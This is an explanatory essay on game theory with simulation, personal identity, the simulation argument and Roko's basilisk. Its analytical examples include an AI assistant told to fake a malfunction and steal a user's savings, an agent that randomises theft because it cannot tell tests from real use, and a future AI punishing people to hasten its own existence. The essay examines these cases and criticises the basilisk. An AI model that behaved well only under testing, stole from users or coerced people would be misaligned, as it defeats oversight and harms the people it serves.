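The predictor in Newcomb's problem follows a fixed rule and has nothing to gain or lose. A predictor with its own interests would have to decide whether a forecast was worth the resources it would take, and the person being forecast would try to anticipate that decision. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

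### Alice and the AI assistant

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to learn the other's move before choosing their own. In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that earns no interest, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble could tell the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000.

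If Alice trusts the assistant, Bobble earns six times as much by betraying her as by cooperating. She expects betrayal and leaves her money in the bank, so both miss out on $25,000.

Bobble then gives Alice part of the assistant's code. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to run it in an isolated test environment and find out what the assistant will do. The assistant can't tell that this is a test, or at least can't act on it. If she does run the test, Alice trusts the assistant only if it is going to cooperate. The table shows the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

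| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant betrays her |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates it first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Bobble always cooperated, Alice could save $7,000 by not checking, but if she never checked, Bobble would betray her. So when they make a deal, both choose partly at random. Each is willing to do this only if their own options are worth the same on average.

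Let q be the probability that Bobble betrays her. Alice's options are worth:

Trust blindly: 25(1 − q) − 100q

Simulate: 25(1 − q) − 7

These are equal when 100q = 7, so Bobble betrays her with probability 7/100. Now let s be the probability that Alice simulates. Cooperating earns Bobble 25 whether or not she checks, while betrayal earns 150 only if she doesn't:

Cooperate: 25

Betray: 150(1 − s)

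These are equal when 1 − s is 25/150, or 1/6. Alice therefore simulates Bobble five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25, or $16,250, and Bobble gains $25,000. Without a deal, neither would gain anything. Bobble still steals her money about once in 86 games, when it chooses betrayal and she doesn't check.

The option to simulate makes a good outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is another equilibrium with no deal. If Bobble betrays at least 72 percent of the time, the programmer's fee is at least as much as Alice could expect to gain by simulating, so she walks away. Bobble's choice then makes no difference, so it has no reason to change.

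### Why cheaper simulation need not mean more of it

In the equilibrium where Alice and Bobble make a deal, Alice has to simulate just often enough to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and betraying her. The programmer's fee doesn't affect what Bobble earns from either choice, so lowering it wouldn't make Alice simulate more often. The fee affects how often Bobble betrays her instead. If simulation costs c thousand dollars, Bobble betrays her c percent of the time.

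| Cost of simulation | Bobble betrays | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $14,000 | 14% | 5 times in 6 | $7,500 | $25,000 |

Alice gets the whole benefit when simulation gets cheaper, because the assistant is more honest and each check costs less. If a simulation costs more than $20,000, it isn't worthwhile and she walks away.

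Checking less can also help people who deal with each other repeatedly. *Disentangling trust from cooperation (2025)* modelled players who monitor a partner less once that partner has cooperated. These players raised overall cooperation when the temptation to cheat was high. They also coped well with accidental mistakes by cooperative partners, since they didn't notice the ones made in rounds they weren't monitoring.

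### Games where simulation does harm

Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes a better outcome possible for both players if it takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can hurt one or both players.

Suppose Alice invites Bob to start a business that would earn each of them 100. Bob would keep his share in an account with a four-letter password. If Alice guessed the password, she could steal the money, which would leave her with 200 and Bob with −10. But there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send her to jail, at a cost of 999. She therefore doesn't try, and the business goes ahead.

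If Alice can easily simulate Bob choosing his password, she will learn it and take the money. Bob foresees this and refuses the deal. Both would have been better off if simulating him had been too difficult. Alice can't rescue the deal by promising not to simulate him, because once the money is in the account, she will have a reason to break her promise.

Simulation can also hurt the player who uses it. In the next game, Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and each cell lists Alice's payoff first.

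| | Bob chooses left | Bob chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice chooses up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Alice chooses down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, Bob does better choosing left whatever Alice does. She therefore chooses down and gets 2, while he gets 1. If she can simulate him, the game has another equilibrium, in which he chooses right because he expects her to see this and respond with up. He then gets 2 and she gets 1. Because Alice can see his choice in advance, Bob can commit to it.

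### Players who can read or simulate each other

Alice can simulate Bobble's assistant, but Bobble can't simulate Alice. In other games, the players can examine each other. The usual test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation.

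In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a version in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs that neither player could profitably replace. For example, both could submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Anyone who submitted a different program would face defection and get at most 1 instead of 3. However, two programs that would behave identically could still fail to cooperate because of a trivial difference in their code.

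A more flexible program looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier work showed that two copies of this program both find the proof if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must prove that the other will cooperate before it does so itself. This follows from *Löb's theorem*. If a suitable logical system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. These programs satisfy that condition because they cooperate whenever they find a proof of cooperation.

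Real players usually know less about each other than this. Duclaux and colleagues analysed *partial transparency*, where a program receives only some information about its opponent. They proved that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other player sees, the stable outcomes are the same as in the original game, apart from equilibria in which players choose programs at random. For example, a program that behaved well on a fixed set of tests could still defect in any situation the tests didn't cover. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater transparency increased cooperation.

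Language models can already predict what some programs will do by reading their code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time when descriptive names had been replaced, and about 84 percent when almost every word that hinted at the code's purpose had been removed. The models did worse on programs that made random choices. These programs were short and complete, unlike the records of a person's life.

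Players can also predict each other by simulation, but the process can go on forever if each simulates the other simulating them. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, examine a device that avoids this problem. Before two AI agents play, the device simulates their game and shows both of them the result. The simulated agents also watch a simulation before they play, and so on. At each level, there is a small chance, such as 1 percent, that the device doesn't run another simulation and the agents have to act immediately.

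A single simulation wouldn't help. Agents who had just watched it would know that they were real and that their choices could no longer influence each other, so they would defect. With many levels of simulation, an agent who has watched a hundred simulations could be real or inside the hundred-and-first.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless they have seen someone defect in a simulation. The probability that another level lies above them is p. All that matters to each agent is what its real version receives. If an agent defects and is real, it gets 5. If it is simulated, every agent above it sees the defection and defects too, so its real version gets only 1:

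Cooperate: 3

Defect: (1 − p) × 5 + p × 1 = 5 − 4p

Cooperation is better when p is above one half. If p is 99 percent, defecting is worth only 1.04. This reasoning doesn't require a solution to Newcomb's problem, because a simulated agent's choice affects what the agents above it see.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. As in repeated games, mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so are some unfair arrangements. For example, one agent could insist on defecting against a cooperative partner whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

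The device works only if the agents can't tell a simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange when the agents are simple programs. In one example, Alice and Bob are each willing to give a large sum to charity if the other does too. They send programs to Cecile, a trusted third party, who runs the nested simulations and donates what the real versions choose. The programs receive only lists of numbers, so nothing in their input reveals which version is real. If the agents had to make the donations through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing replicas of the banks for the simulations.

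### Randomising against the simulator

In the 2023 model, simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, even if that player uses a random number generator. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes that simulation reveals only the probabilities. If Alice played against a robot that chose rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, the first kind of simulation would let her win every time, while the second would not help her. The second kind is closer to the brain scan that could show only that Ruth was 60 percent likely to refuse.

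This change ruins the simplest trust game. In the 2024 version, cooperation earns Alice and Bob 20 each, betrayal costs her 100 and earns him 100, and simulation costs 2, all in thousands of dollars. Bob chooses a robot to act for him. If Alice simulates it and finds that it cooperates 99 percent of the time, she will still trust it. Bob can therefore keep lowering the figure until it reaches 100/120, or five times in six. At that point, her average gain from trusting the robot is

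(5/6) × 20 − (1/6) × 100 = 0

She then has no profit to cover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate. Without that check, Bob would betray her, so the only equilibrium is for her to walk away.

Simulation helps again if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can use a safer arrangement in which cooperation earns each of them 10, while betrayal costs her 25 and earns him 25. If Bob's robot cooperates less than about 88 percent of the time, she will switch to this arrangement and he will earn less, so he has a reason not to go below that rate. In the resulting equilibrium, he usually submits a robot that cooperates at that rate, but 8 percent of the time he submits one that always betrays her. Alice sometimes simulates and sometimes offers partial trust without checking. On these figures, she gains about $3,400 on average and he gains about $17,200.

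Randomness that the simulator can't predict can even make cooperation easier. If Alice could learn only how likely Bob was to choose each password, he could pick one at random and safely join her business.

An agent may also randomise because it can't tell whether it is being tested. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them (2025)* describes an AI agent that can invest a user's money, which is worth 1 to the agent, or steal it, which is worth 3. The user runs it once in simulation and gives it nothing if it steals there. If it steals with probability t each time, its average payoff is

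(1 − t) × (1 + 2t)

The agent's expected payoff is highest when t, its probability of stealing, is one quarter. The payoff is then 9/8, slightly more than the 1 the agent would get by always investing. One test therefore makes theft much less attractive but doesn't eliminate it. If the user ran two independent tests and rejected the agent for stealing in either, the agent's best strategy would be never to steal.

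Simpler methods can also defeat a simulation. Bobble could give Alice fake code or change the assistant after she tested it. If the assistant recognised the test, it might behave well only while someone was watching.

### Doing the opposite

In 1965, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that someone intent on being unpredictable could succeed even if earlier causes determine every human choice. Suppose Ruth wants above all to prove a predictor wrong. If she has the same information and computing power as the predictor, she can calculate its prediction and do the opposite.

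David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both Ruth and the predictor could finish their calculations. The time the predictor needs to work out the result of Ruth's reasoning depends on how long she calculates, and the time she needs depends on how long the predictor calculates. Suppose each needs at least a minute more than the other uses. If Ruth calculates for ten minutes, the predictor needs at least eleven, but then she needs at least twelve. Either could finish if the other's time were fixed, but no pair of times lets both finish. Ruth can escape prediction if she has enough extra time, but nothing guarantees that she will.

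A player who wants to defy a prediction doesn't have to calculate it if the predictor tells her its forecast. If it announces that she will give, she refuses, and if it announces that she will refuse, she gives. No announcement can be correct, but the predictor may still know exactly what she will do. For example, it could tell her that she will give and put the correct prediction, that she will refuse, in a sealed envelope.

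Randomising, or doing the opposite of what the simulator predicts, doesn't help once the choice is in the past. Ruth can't read the system's verdict in 2126 and change the reply she sent in March 2026. If she decided by tossing a coin, her refusal is still in the archive. The coin toss would affect a judgement of her motives, though, since nothing about her would explain why she refused instead of giving.

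### When the simulator acts, and why

The deal between Alice and Bobble works because Alice simulates the assistant before she hands over her money. If the simulation shows that it plans to betray her, she can keep her $100,000. If she could simulate the assistant only after the theft, even a perfect model would not protect her savings. A judge in 2126 would be in the same position with Ruth, because nothing it learned could change whether the fund received her $500.

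Kovařík and colleagues also assume that the simulator always *best-responds*, meaning that she makes the best move for herself given what she has learned. Alice refuses to trust a dishonest assistant because refusing saves her money. Suppose Bobble had already taken her money, and she could spend another $10,000 to ruin the company but would recover nothing. If she cared only about her own money, she wouldn't do this, and Bobble would have no reason to fear it. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption limits where their results apply. They don't analyse a simulator who would pay to punish Bobble anyway, out of anger or because she had bound herself to do so before the theft.

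## Would a simulated person be you, and could you be one?

If Alice paid to ruin Bobble after the theft, she would at least be punishing the company that took her money. To punish Ruth, a system in 2126 would first have to reconstruct her from the archive, and the result might be somebody else. Ruth, who seems to be reading the fund's letter in March 2026, could also be a simulation running much later. Whether a reconstruction would be Ruth depends on what makes someone the same person over time, while whether Ruth could be a simulation depends on how many minds have experiences like hers.

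### What makes someone the same person

Suppose Ruth had a twin who matched her molecule for molecule. The twin would have her memories and character, but if someone killed Ruth, the twin's survival would not save her. Chalmers (2014) uses such a twin in *Mind Uploading* to separate two meanings of "identical". The twins are *qualitatively* identical, because they have the same properties, but not *numerically* identical, because they are two people. So a perfect likeness isn't enough to be the same person, and philosophers disagree about what else it takes.

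Under the bodily view, a person survives only as long as her brain or living body does. Ruth's did not last until 2126, so nothing built from her archive could be her. Under the psychological view, she survives if a later person has the right kind of mental continuity with her, which includes having her memories and having mental states caused by her earlier ones. Under the further-fact view, being the same person is something more than continuity of body and mind, such as having the same soul. If this view is right, a reconstruction could match Ruth in every respect without being her, and no examination would reveal that it wasn't her.

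A 2009 survey asked 931 professional philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Of these, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies.

| View of identity | Share of philosophers | Of these, called it survival | Called it death |
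|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Bodily | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

Chalmers finds strong arguments both for and against the view that a computer copy of someone's brain would be that person. If engineers replaced 1 percent of a man's brain with equivalent circuits every month for 100 months, it would be hard to name a month in which he died. Speeding up the process doesn't seem to make a difference in principle, so perhaps he would also survive an instant replacement. But if engineers copied his brain and left the original unharmed, most people would say that the original was still him and the copy was someone new. It is then unclear why destroying the original would turn the copy into him. Chalmers leans towards thinking he would survive being copied if the process destroyed his brain, but says he would hesitate before trying it.

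Chalmers also considers people who died without a brain scan. A superintelligent system might reconstruct Einstein from his writings, recordings, genetic material and other people's testimony. An optimist would compare this to Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would say that at best a copy of him had survived. Chalmers thinks people will probably judge such a reconstruction as they judge ordinary copying. But he is asking about a reconstruction that works almost exactly as Einstein's brain did, and Ruth's archive is consistent with many different minds.

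### The right memories and the wrong thoughts

Suppose the system builds a woman who remembers Ruth's childhood, her job and the evening she read the letter. Every memory checkable against the archive is correct. But Ruth refused because she distrusted the charity, while this woman remembers hoping that the research would fail. The archive had no record of what Ruth was thinking, so the system filled the gap with a thought that some other people who refused have had.

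The mistake makes no difference under the bodily view, since the woman isn't Ruth anyway. Under the further-fact view, it doesn't settle whether she is Ruth, because she could be Ruth with a false memory or a stranger with mostly true ones.

Under the psychological view, one false memory probably doesn't settle whether the reconstruction is Ruth. People often misremember why they did things and remain the same people. But when Ruth misremembers, nearly everything else in her mind still comes from her own past. The reconstruction's accurate memories also trace back to Ruth, through her messages and her interview, but the system produced the spiteful thought from facts about other people. The more gaps the system fills this way, the weaker the case for calling the woman Ruth, and the psychological view doesn't specify exactly where that case fails.

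The woman built from Ruth's archive couldn't tell which of her memories to trust. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes someone who learns that she has received memories from another person's childhood, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. That person should believe that somebody once held such a bear, but not that she did. The woman built from the archive is in a worse position, because she can't infer that anyone had the spiteful thought she remembers.

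### Two women from one archive

The system could also build two women who fit the records equally well, one who remembers distrusting the charity and one who remembers being short of money. If both were numerically identical to Ruth, they would also be identical to each other. But they are two people, who could be in different rooms and disagree about why Ruth refused, so they can't both be Ruth.

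Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. If two candidates are equally closely related, the natural result is that neither is Ruth. But if the operators then deleted one, the other might become Ruth without changing at all. Chalmers notes that some people find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on what happens to somebody else.

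In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit considered a person whose two brain hemispheres go into separate bodies and both continue to work well. He held that the original person is not identical to either of the resulting people, but has a relation to both that contains what matters in survival. This relation consists of psychological continuity and connections such as memory and intention. Unlike identity, it can hold between one person and several later ones.

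For Parfit, then, what matters is how strongly each of the two women is connected to Ruth, not which of them is really Ruth. Both have the connections that the archive preserved, but at least one has a motive that Ruth never had. On Parfit's view, both women could continue Ruth's life to some extent, but that wouldn't help a judge decide which of them to believe about the letter.

### Blaming the copy

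Under the bodily view, neither woman existed in 2026, so punishing either for Ruth's refusal would be like punishing someone for what her sister did. Under the further-fact view, a judge could never check whether the relevant fact held.

On the psychological view, a copy could deserve blame for the original person's choices. A copy built from an accurate scan would remember making those choices, would have the same character, and might still stand by the original's reasons. Parfit thought that blame could weaken as these connections weakened. He imagined a 90-year-old Nobel Peace Prize winner who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was 20, and suggested that the man may no longer deserve punishment.

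Another problem with charging the spiteful reconstruction with malice is that neither woman refused the fund out of malice, which is what the judge condemns. Ruth refused the letter without malice, and the fund never wrote to the malicious reconstruction. The reconstruction may have an unpleasant character, but the system gave it to her.

Even a perfect copy of a guilty person may not share the guilt. If Ruth really had been malicious and the system made 1,000 perfect copies of her, treating them all as fully guilty would lead to 1,000 punishments for one refusal. Chalmers raises a similar question about rights. If a man's original brain survives copying, it seems natural that he keeps his possessions and the copy has no claim to them. A judge who thinks a copy has no claim to Ruth's savings needs a reason to think it shares her guilt.

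The judge can still reach a verdict about the real Ruth, who is dead, just as historians judge dead people without bringing them back. Whether the reconstruction is Ruth matters when the judge wants somebody to answer for the refusal or suffer for it.

### How many people live in simulations

Bostrom's 2003 argument is about the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, count only ancestor simulations detailed enough for the simulated brains to have conscious experiences. Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that ever become able to run these, N the average number of simulations of its whole history that each such civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. The fraction of people who live in simulations is then

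pNH ÷ (pNH + H) = pN ÷ (pN + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in 100 reaches the stage, and the ones that reach it run an average of 10,000 simulations each. Then pN is 100, and 100/101 of all these people, or about 99 percent, live in simulations. If the average were ten simulations, pN would be 0.1 and the fraction would be about 9 percent.

The fraction is therefore close to 1 unless pN is small. Bostrom thinks an advanced civilisation could run an enormous number of simulations. By his estimate, a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humanity in a second, using less than a millionth of its computing power. So if pN is small, either almost no civilisations reach the stage or almost none of those that do want to run many simulations. Bostrom concludes that if neither is true, we are almost certainly in a simulation.

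Bostrom and Kulczycki found a mistake in the formula for the fraction of people who are simulated, which treats all civilisations as having the same average population. Suppose there are only two civilisations. One dies out after 900 billion people have lived in it. The other runs ten simulations of its history after 100 billion people have lived in it. The formula gives 5/6, or 83 percent, but the true fraction is half, because there are 1,000 billion people inside simulations and 1,000 billion outside.

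They offer two repairs. One is to assume that civilisations that never run many simulations don't have vastly larger early populations than those that do. This repair would still work if their early populations were up to a million times larger. The other is to count only people at a particular place in history, such as the person whose birth was the billionth closest to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Each history can contain only one such person, so its total population no longer matters.

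The argument does not settle which of the three alternatives is true. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, reads Bostrom as thinking there is about a one-third chance that simulated people greatly outnumber everyone else. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, reports that Bostrom puts the probability that we are simulated at around 20 percent.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

You need a principle about *self-locating belief*, which is belief about which individual in the world you are, to get from a fraction of people to a probability about yourself. Elga defends one with the story of Dr Evil, who is on an impregnable moon base, preparing to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force tells him, in a message he knows to be true, that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the base. The duplicate's experiences are indistinguishable from his own, including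 that of reading this message. The Force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't.

Nobody can reach the real Dr Evil, and he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate. But Elga argues that anyone reading the message should think he has a 50 percent chance of being the duplicate, and should surrender to avoid the risk of torture.

Under Elga's *indifference principle*, if you are sure that several individuals in your world are in states you couldn't tell apart from your own, you should think yourself equally likely to be any of them. You need a reason to believe the others exist, so the mere possibility of a brain in a vat with your experiences doesn't give you a 50 percent chance of being one. The matching states can occur at different times. Elga describes a man locked in the boot of his car who knows he will wake at one o'clock and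 again at two, with no memory of the first waking. When he wakes, he should give each hour a probability of one half. By the same reasoning, a simulation run in 2126 could matter to someone reading a letter in 2026.

Bostrom's version is looser because it considers everyone with human-type experiences. He holds that if nothing about your experiences suggests whether they are simulated, your probability of being simulated should equal the fraction of those people who are simulated.

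Elga supports the even split with an argument about a coin. Researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps and toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads. The result doesn't affect the duplication. In the morning, Al and his duplicate wake, and each wonders which of the two he is.

- If one of them learned that he was Al, he should still give heads a probability of 10 percent. So "tails, and I'm Al" is nine times as likely as "heads, and I'm Al".
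- Now suppose that only one man wakes: Al after heads, or the duplicate after tails. Elga argues that waking tells him nothing about the coin, so heads is still 10 percent likely. That makes "tails, and I'm the duplicate" nine times as likely as "heads, and I'm Al".

"Tails, and I'm Al" and "tails, and I'm the duplicate" are therefore equally likely. The same holds for heads, so each man should think he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate.

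### Objections to indifference

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this argument is circular, because a claim Elga makes about the case where only one man wakes is justified only if the even split is already correct. Suppose a man trusts his memories enough to be 90 percent sure he is Al. He would give "heads, and I'm Al" a probability of 0.9 × 10 = 9 percent, and "tails, and I'm the duplicate" 0.1 × 90 = 9 percent. If he then learned that one of these was true, he would think heads 50 percent likely. His probability for heads would stay at 10 percent only if he had started out thinking he was equally likely to be Al or the duplicate. Elga would reply that this man trusts his memories too much, since whichever man woke would have the same memories and feel equally relieved to be Al.

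In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson doubts that ignorance can justify any exact probability. A roulette player has good reasons to give each number the same chance, but Al has no comparable reason to think he is 50 percent likely to be the duplicate. He could instead give both possibilities the same range, such as 20 to 80 percent. Weatherson compares Al to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a die to choose which of six horses to back. Jane knows the die has a one-in-six chance of landing on two, but she knows nothing about the horses. When she hears Mack celebrating a win, she learns that the die landed on two only if horse two won. Her probability that the die landed on two is now as vague as her opinion about whether horse two won.

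Weatherson also shows that with infinitely many duplicates, equal probabilities would mean giving each one a probability of zero, even though you are certain to be one of them. But his objection about vagueness may not help Dr Evil much, because surrendering still seems wise if the risk of torture is somewhere between 20 and 80 percent.

Elga admits that he is uncomfortable with a different consequence, which is that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of brains with the same experiences as his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr Evil with millions.

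Weatherson objects to Bostrom's looser principle in *Are You a Sim?* (2003). Suppose 90 percent of people are simulated, and you stub your toe while watching baseball and thinking about Bostrom's argument, a combination almost nobody else has experienced. Weatherson coins the word "suman" for an unsimulated person who has had this experience or a simulated person who hasn't. Almost all simulated people are sumans, so about 90 percent of all people are. If your confidence that you belong to a group should match the fraction of people who belong to it, you should be 90 percent sure that you are simulated and about 90 percent sure that you are a suman. But you have had the experience, so you are a suman only if you are not simulated, and you can't consistently be that sure of both.

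A defender could avoid the contradiction by counting only people who share your evidence, which here means people who have had the experience with the toe. But the 90 percent figure then applies to you only if simulated people are as likely as others to have experiences like yours. Weatherson argues that having no reason to think one group is more likely to have them is not a reason to think both groups are equally likely. He concludes that a person can rationally remain very confident of being human. Bostrom (2005) responded in *The simulation argument*.

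### Evidence from inside a simulation

Someone who has always lived in a simulation has observed only the simulated world, so her knowledge of computers is poor evidence about what real civilisations can do. In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch accuses Bostrom of doubting evidence selectively, because he relies on what we have learned about the limits of computing but sets aside our equally good evidence that we have human bodies.

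Thomas tries to avoid this by first assuming that you are not simulated, in which case your evidence describes the real world. On that assumption, you might think there is a 1 percent chance that simulated people like you outnumber real ones by a million to one, and a 99 percent chance that there are no simulated people like you. The expected ratio is then 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 to one. Thomas proves from a form of the indifference principle that your odds of being simulated are at least that high, provided nothing else you know is relevant.

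The result depends on what the 1 percent means. In Thomas's argument, it is the probability that all these simulated people exist, assuming you aren't simulated. If it were your overall probability that they exist, your chance of being one of them could be no more than 1 percent. But you would then have to accept that if you aren't simulated, the chance that they exist is only about one in 100 million. People who find it incredible that the odds of being simulated are 10,000 to one may prefer this, though it is an extremely confident prediction about the future.

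### When a computation might be conscious

All of these arguments assume that simulated people have experiences. Functionalists think consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact and not on what they are made of, so in their view a computer organised like Ruth's brain would be conscious. Others think computation isn't enough, and some hold that only living things can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a person who knew no Chinese could follow written rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding a word, and that a computer running a program understands no more than the person does.

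Chalmers defends functionalism with another case of gradual replacement. Engineers swap a woman's neurons one at a time for circuits that respond to signals in exactly the same way. Her behaviour never changes, so she keeps saying that everything seems normal. If the final system isn't conscious, her experience must have vanished suddenly when one tiny part changed, or faded while she failed to notice. Chalmers finds both very unlikely, so he thinks she would stay conscious throughout.

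Chalmers thinks a simulated person could be conscious, because consciousness, like computing, depends on organisation. He agrees with critics that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but points out that a simulated computer really is a computer. His argument doesn't prove that consciousness is like computing, since it relies on how implausible the alternatives seem, and he accepts that nobody knows why brains are conscious either.

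Even if Chalmers is right, his argument covers only systems that reproduce the brain part by part, so it doesn't show that every system that gives Ruth's answers has her experiences. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. Its answers could be as good as a person's, although it does nothing but search the list.

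### Prediction without a person inside

Most methods of predicting Ruth are closer to Block's machine than to a copy of her brain. Even a functionalist has no obvious reason to think that computing the weighted sum in a ridge regression feels like anything, however accurate the weights are.

A digital twin is a harder case, because language models are far more complicated and there is no settled test for consciousness. But the self-location arguments require more than consciousness alone. Under Elga's principle, Ruth could be the twin only if its experience were indistinguishable from hers, with the same apparent memories and sensations. Bostrom's argument requires experience of a human kind. A twin's "no" to a question about charity letters gives us no obvious reason to believe it has either kind of experience.

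| What the system runs | If functionalists are right | If computation isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| A regression on survey answers | Nobody Ruth might be | Nobody |
| A digital twin | No evident reason to expect experience like hers | Nobody |
| A rough simulation of her reasoning | Unclear | Nobody |
| A working duplicate of her brain, in matching surroundings | Somebody Ruth might be | Nobody |

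A rough simulation might represent both Ruth's distrust of the charity and her bank balance, and combine them in the order she did. That could be enough to predict her refusal and give the right reason for it, without including what the letter looked like or how she felt. Functionalists disagree about how much detail consciousness requires, so they could disagree about whether this simulation was conscious.

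Simulations can also be conscious without being accurate. If the 1,000 candidate minds built from Ruth's archive were all conscious, 30 of them would be thinking of her father as they read the letter. If the real Ruth was thinking of him too, she could rule out being any of the other 970, and further details of her evening would rule out more. Few or none might match her closely enough for Elga's principle to apply. Bostrom's looser principle could still count all 1,000, since they would be people of the same general kind as her. So Ruth might have some reason to wonder whether she was simulated even if most of the simulations were wrong about her.

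How much this should affect her choice depends on what she expects the system to do. Suppose it offers her great-grandchildren $10,000 if it predicts that she gives the $500, as before. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will simulate her brain instead of using statistics, and a 50 percent chance that such a simulation would have her experiences. The chance that a simulation with her experiences exists is therefore 5 percent. If she considers herself equally likely to be the person or the simulation in that case, she has a 2.5 percent chance of being the simulation. For a causal decision theorist, giving is worth 0.025 × $10,000, or $250, against an expected cost of 0.975 × $500, or $487.50, so she should keep her money even if she is certain that the system will predict her correctly.

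## Would a future system have reason to judge or punish people living now?

A judge in 2126 cannot change the reply Ruth sent a century earlier, so punishing her, or a copy of her, seems pointless. In July 2010, Roko argued on LessWrong that a future system might still have a reason to do it. People call the argument *Roko's basilisk*, after a mythical reptile whose glance kills, because merely learning of it would supposedly put a person at risk. It has frightened some readers, but it is weak because it works only if several doubtful claims are all true. Most LessWrong users who discussed it rejected it at once.

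### What Roko argued

In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, Roko wrote that markets pay people for being useful to others, while efficient charities have no comparable way to reward their donors. His next post, a day later, described a frightening incentive to donate. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation, hoped to create a powerful AI that would pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, because more than 150,000 people die every day and it might save them.

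Suppose people were spending $1 billion a year building the system, and progress was proportional to spending. Ruth's $500 would bring the system forward by about 16 seconds, and about 27 people die in that time. A system that weighed harms against benefits this way might think it worthwhile to frighten her into giving. Roko suggested that it might therefore punish everyone who had known about the risk of human extinction and hadn't given all their spare income to reducing it. People who had never considered the subject would be safe, since no threat could have influenced them.

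Later versions drop the good intentions. They consider any system whose goals would be better served if it existed sooner, or in more possible futures. Both versions depend on six premises:

1. Somebody will build a system that would consider such a punishment.
2. The system can identify or reconstruct the people who knew about it and didn't help.
3. Those people can predict the system well enough for its policy to influence them.
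4. The system gains by carrying out the threat.
5. The person it punishes is the one who refused, or someone that person cares about.
6. No rival system is as likely to punish people for helping.

If each premise had a 10 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be one in a million. The 10 percent is arbitrary, and a defender could answer that a terrible enough punishment outweighs its tiny probability, so each premise needs to be tested separately.

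### Would anyone build it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and proposed coherent extrapolated volition, said there was about zero chance that a friendly AI would torture people for not helping. He said that if he had expected a design to do that, he would have built a different one. Most builders would also have a personal reason to avoid such a design, since they don't give away all their spare income and could be punished themselves.

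The threat could also backfire. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (Rob Bensinger, 2015) quotes a commenter who told Roko that threats of torture would bring a "bloodthirsty pitchfork-wielding mob" to the institute's gates instead of donations. Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

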